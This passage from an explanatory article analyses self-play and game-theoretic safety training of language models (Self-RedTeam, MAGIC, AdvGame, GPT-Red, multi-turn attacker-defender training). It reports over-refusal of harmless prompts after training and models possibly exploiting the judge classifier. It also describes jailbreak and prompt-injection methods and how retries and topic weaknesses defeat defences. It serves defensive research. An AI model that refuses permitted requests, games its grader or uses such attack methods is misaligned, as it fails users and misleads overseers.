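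Random numbers helped less here because some models often didn't call the random-number tool. Gemma 4 called it in only 7% of its decisions in the games with larger prizes. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied a model's past choices could gain about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

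A developer who has already solved the game can avoid both problems by leaving the randomisation to ordinary code, as Gemp and colleagues do when they draw an instruction and pass it to the model. The code gives the model one definite instruction at a time and never the probabilities. The attacker must not be able to predict the draw, so the code needs a random source that doesn't depend on anything the user can see or control.

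## What does self-play training of language models add, and what does it prove?

Self-play training needs no list of moves. An attacker model and a defender model can write any text, a judge scores the result, and reinforcement learning makes each model more likely to write what scored well. This training can find attacks that no designer listed, but it lacks the calculations that bound the defender's worst-case loss.

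### How the loop works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to play both roles. One round of their method, Self-RedTeam, goes as follows:

1. A program draws a seed, which is either a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites the seed. It aims for a harmful reply, or for the refusal of a harmless request.
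3. As the defender, the model replies to the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed or the attacker's reasoning.
4. A classifier acts as the judge. It decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and for refusing harmful prompts only, and loses points otherwise. The attacker gets the opposite score.
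6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its results in both roles.

A sequence-form solver works through every conversation in the tree and stops when the saddle-point gap is small enough. Self-RedTeam instead trains on 26,000 seeds, which lead to only a tiny fraction of the messages a user could send, and relies on the network to generalise to the rest. Each update moves a model slightly towards a better reply to its current opponent, not to a best response. The developer deploys the last model, but the last iterate may not converge even when the average of the iterates does.

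Nobody measures a gap either. The developer sees only how often each side wins, which can hide a large worst-case loss. For example, a defender who can review only one message and always picks message 1 may win often in training if attackers only strike early, but it would miss a later strike.

### A theorem about equilibrium defenders

Liu and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem: at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. In their idealised game, the defender's score is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. (The defender's loss is this score with its sign reversed.) The theorem has four premises:

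- The game is zero-sum, so the attacker minimises the score that the defender maximises.
- The defender can always refuse, and a refusal scores at least 0.
- The attacker can send any prompt.
- The players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt z. An attacker who always sends z would keep the score at −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the equilibrium score is −1. But a defender who refuses everything scores at least 0 against any attacker. The defender could therefore improve by switching, which contradicts equilibrium.

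The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful assistant, because a model that refuses everything also satisfies its conclusion. Self-RedTeam discourages that solution by including harmless seeds and penalising unnecessary refusals.

Training doesn't establish that the players reach equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee convergence to one. They point out that nearly all of the defender's replies to its own attacker became harmless during training, but this attacker isn't a best response to the defender. The theorem implies that no prompt gets an unsafe reply at equilibrium, yet after training, Qwen2.5-14B still gave harmful replies to 37.2% of the adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak test set.

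Training also limits the attacker, which must rewrite a given seed, is rewarded for preserving the seed's intent, and is penalized for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues treat their extra rewards as restrictions on the allowed strategies and claim that the theorem still applies unchanged. But under these restrictions the defender must not refuse benign prompts, and the attacker must remain able to produce them. That seems to rule out both strategies in the proof, the defender that refuses everything and the attacker that always sends z. The proof can probably be repaired with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and an attacker that concentrates its harmful prompts on z, but this needs further assumptions about which strategies are allowed.

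The training score also differs from the score in the idealised game. It is the sum of one term for harmlessness and one for correct refusals. If the two terms have equal weight, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels benign scores 0, the same as a refusal. A score of 0 then no longer implies a safe reply, and the theorem's conclusion may fail for disguised requests that the judge labels benign.

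### What training against a moving opponent improves

The experiments give better reasons to use self-play than the theorem does. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods also included training on ordinary helpful answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 74.2% to 50.5% with fixed attacks and to 37.2% with self-play. Compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious fell slightly, from 99.2% to 98.8% with fixed attacks and to 96.9% with self-play.

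Self-play without the helpful answers reduced attack success further, to 27.2%. But the model's win rate on a test of general instruction-following fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, while the version with helpful answers scored 38.1%.

Training against a defender that also changes keeps the attacker from relying on one tactic. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

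These gains don't seem to come only from exploiting the judge. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier as the judge and tested it with the original one, attack success on WildJailbreak still fell from 86.4% to 44.1%.

However, each training game consists of one prompt and one reply, and the defence transfers only partly to longer conversations. The success rate of a multi-turn attack fell from 76% to 66% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 88% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

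### Requiring a good reply to every prompt

The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If the defender randomises, a Nash equilibrium can include unsafe replies. Suppose there are two prompts. The defender's best reply to the first is a refusal, which scores 0, and its best reply to the second is a safe answer, which scores 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the attacker sent the second prompt, the defender would reply unsafely half the time and give the best answer otherwise, for an average score of 0. The attacker therefore gains nothing by switching prompts. The defender can't improve its score either, because it already gives the best reply to the only prompt it receives, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

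*MAGIC* avoids this problem by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be the best available after every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The attacker chooses its best prompt given those replies. If every prompt has a safe fallback that scores at least 0, every reply that the defender might give at such an equilibrium also scores at least 0. Otherwise, the defender could raise its score by replacing a negative-scoring reply with the fallback.

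This conclusion is stronger, but it also needs a stronger premise, that the defender already gives the best-scoring reply to every possible prompt. That premise is most of what a developer would want to prove. In training, however, the defender practises only on the prompts its attacker writes. The proof itself doesn't involve the attacker or require a zero-sum game.

*MAGIC* also uses separate models for the two roles, on the grounds that their opposing objectives would conflict if one model were trained on both. It first trains the attacker on worked examples, because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. It then alternates between training the defender and training the attacker, keeping the other model frozen each time.

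*MAGIC* reports greater resistance to attacks without a loss of helpfulness. But by default the same classifier supplies the training rewards and scores safety in the tests, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to exploit the classifier's errors. *MAGIC* checks for this by comparing the classifier's judgements with GPT-4o's.

### The case for non-zero-sum training

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker that gains whenever the defender does badly can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about resisting harmful requests.

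The AdvGame method rewards the attacker when the defender gives a coherent reply of the wrong type for the request. If the request is harmful, the attacker is rewarded for getting a compliant answer, and the defender for deflecting with safe, related information. If the request is harmless, the attacker is rewarded for getting such a deflection, and the defender for complying. Neither the attacker nor the defender gains from gibberish. The two roles again use separate models, because a model that can write attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender.

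Paulus and colleagues also claim that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The game penalises each player for moving away from its original model. If a player can set a separate probability for every possible text, this penalty gives the player's problem a unique solution. They argue that the defender's solution doesn't depend on the attacker, because the defender can optimise its reply to each prompt separately.

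In that argument, the optimal reply can depend on the seed, but the defender has imperfect information and sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless seed can lead to the same prompt, the best reply depends on how often the attacker sends that prompt for each seed, just as the bank's best reply depends on how often thieves and owners ask the same question. The defender's problem then depends on the attacker's strategy, so the argument for uniqueness no longer works as written.

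Even at equilibrium, the defender wouldn't be perfectly safe. The optimal probability of each reply is proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. This is never zero for a reply that the original model might give. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if a safe reply's reward is higher than an unsafe one's by 1, training would ideally reduce the odds of the unsafe reply relative to the safe one by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The unsafe reply becomes rare, but an attacker who can find prompts that made it likely in the original model, or who can retry many times, may still obtain it.

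The experiments compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. All figures are percentages, and higher is better in the last three rows:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
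| Compliance with harmless prompts, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Compliance with harmless prompts, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| General helpfulness, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame resisted these attacks better than Self-RedTeam on both models and scored higher on Arena-Hard, a test that compares answers to general requests. However, the Llama model went from complying with nearly every harmless WildJailbreak prompt to complying with about 70%. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which is fair only for Qwen.

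The results also don't show that non-zero-sum payoffs caused the improvement. Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame also uses separate models, a judge that compares two replies instead of scoring one, and a moving average of recent models to generate the training conversations. For Qwen, removing the moving average raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Scoring replies one at a time raised it to 30.8%, and no longer training the attacker to break the defender raised it to only 16.6%. None of these tests changed only the attacker's reward.

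### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from GPT-5.5 with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. Its main task was prompt injection, which means planting instructions in something a model reads so that the model disobeys its user or developer. The training also included attempts to obtain prohibited content, some over several turns.

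GPT-Red played against a varied population of defenders. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The attacker could query a defender repeatedly before submitting its final attack, so it learned to search for that defender's weaknesses. The rewards were usually asymmetric because a defender also had to complete its original task, so the zero-sum theorem doesn't cover even an idealised version of this training.

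OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in a recreation of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, a setting they had kept out of training. GPT-Red's average success rate across attempts was below 4%, even though it could query GPT-5.6 while preparing its attacks. The human-written attacks from the competition all failed, after Wallace and colleagues corrected one grading error.

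For other, harder tests, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out whole datasets and the domain of agentic coding. The share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted on these tests rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. Many attacks still worked, but the attacks were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed.

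If each attempt succeeded independently 4% of the time, an attacker who could retry would need only 17 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real failures probably cluster in certain tasks, so some tasks would be safer than this and others much less safe. But the competition test left out OpenAI's other product safeguards, which would stop some attacks.

These tests also mostly involve a single planted message or file, so they don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists a person who works toward a harmful goal over a whole conversation.

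### Self-play over several turns

La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers and defenders on conversations of this kind. For each of three open models, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional weights for each role. A judge decided whether each finished conversation was harmful and scored the attacker's progress after every turn. Training used 815 malicious and 900 benign prompts, with 100 of each held out for testing.

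The results on the held-out prompts were as follows, averaged over three versions of each trained model:

| Model | Attack success, both untrained | Trained attacker, untrained defender | Untrained attacker, trained defender | Benign prompts refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 17.0% | 29.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 63.0% | 74.3% | 48.5% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
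| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5% | 17.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.0% |

Training strengthened both the attacker and the defender in all three models. Attack success against the Qwen defender fell by more than half, with almost no increase in refusals. The Gemma defender still failed in nearly half of the conversations. Attack success against the DeepSeek defender fell by only 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few held-out prompts, and its refusals of benign requests rose by more than that.

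Qwen's rise in benign refusals was small on the earlier prompts but larger on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. There, attack success against Qwen fell from 22.4% to 7.1%, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.9% to 7.6%. Attack success against Gemma fell from 69.9% to 52.5%, and its benign refusals rose from 0% to 5.5%. Attack success against DeepSeek fell from 6.0% to 2.2%, while its benign refusals barely changed, from 21.7% to 22.0%.

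La Malfa and colleagues tested these changes for statistical significance on AdvBench and WildJailbreak. The trained defenders' improvements were significant in all six comparisons for Qwen, five of six for Gemma and one of six for DeepSeek. The results are also uncertain because the judge for Qwen and Gemma was another copy of the same frozen model, so it may have missed harm that the defender also failed to recognise.

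### From attack success to the worst case

Qwen's fall from 17.0% to 7.7% comes from testing the trained defender against the untrained attacker. Training the attacker raised its success rate against the untrained defender from 17.0% to 29.0%, so testing with a weak attacker can substantially understate a defender's vulnerability. A stronger attacker gives a better estimate, but its success rate is still only a lower bound on what the strongest possible attacker could achieve, as with the learned best responses in poker.

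AdvGame's Qwen defender shows how loose that bound can be. Attack success was 4.7% on HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts. AdvGame's own attacker reached 11.3% on the HarmBench test set with ten tries per request. Three existing methods that adapt their attacks to the defender reached 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3%. The method that reached 25.3% produces unreadable text, which Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of training. Testing the defender only against AdvGame's own attacker would therefore have shown less than half the attack success that the strongest of these three methods achieved.

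Averages over topics can also hide a weakness that helps an attacker interested in only one topic. The Qwen defender of La Malfa and colleagues improved greatly on AdvBench overall, but attack success on requests about drugs rose from 6% to 18%.

A developer can test the finished defender more rigorously by freezing it and training several new attackers against it from different starting points. If they all fail, the defender is probably harder to break by those methods. But the test still gives only a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. In a finite game, a solver can bound the loss from unexplored branches when the defender's own moves make them unlikely. In dialogue, the attacker chooses the prompt, so it can reach an unexplored branch with certainty. Without another reason to think the defender handles untested prompts safely, the only upper bound on its loss is the largest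 loss possible in the game.
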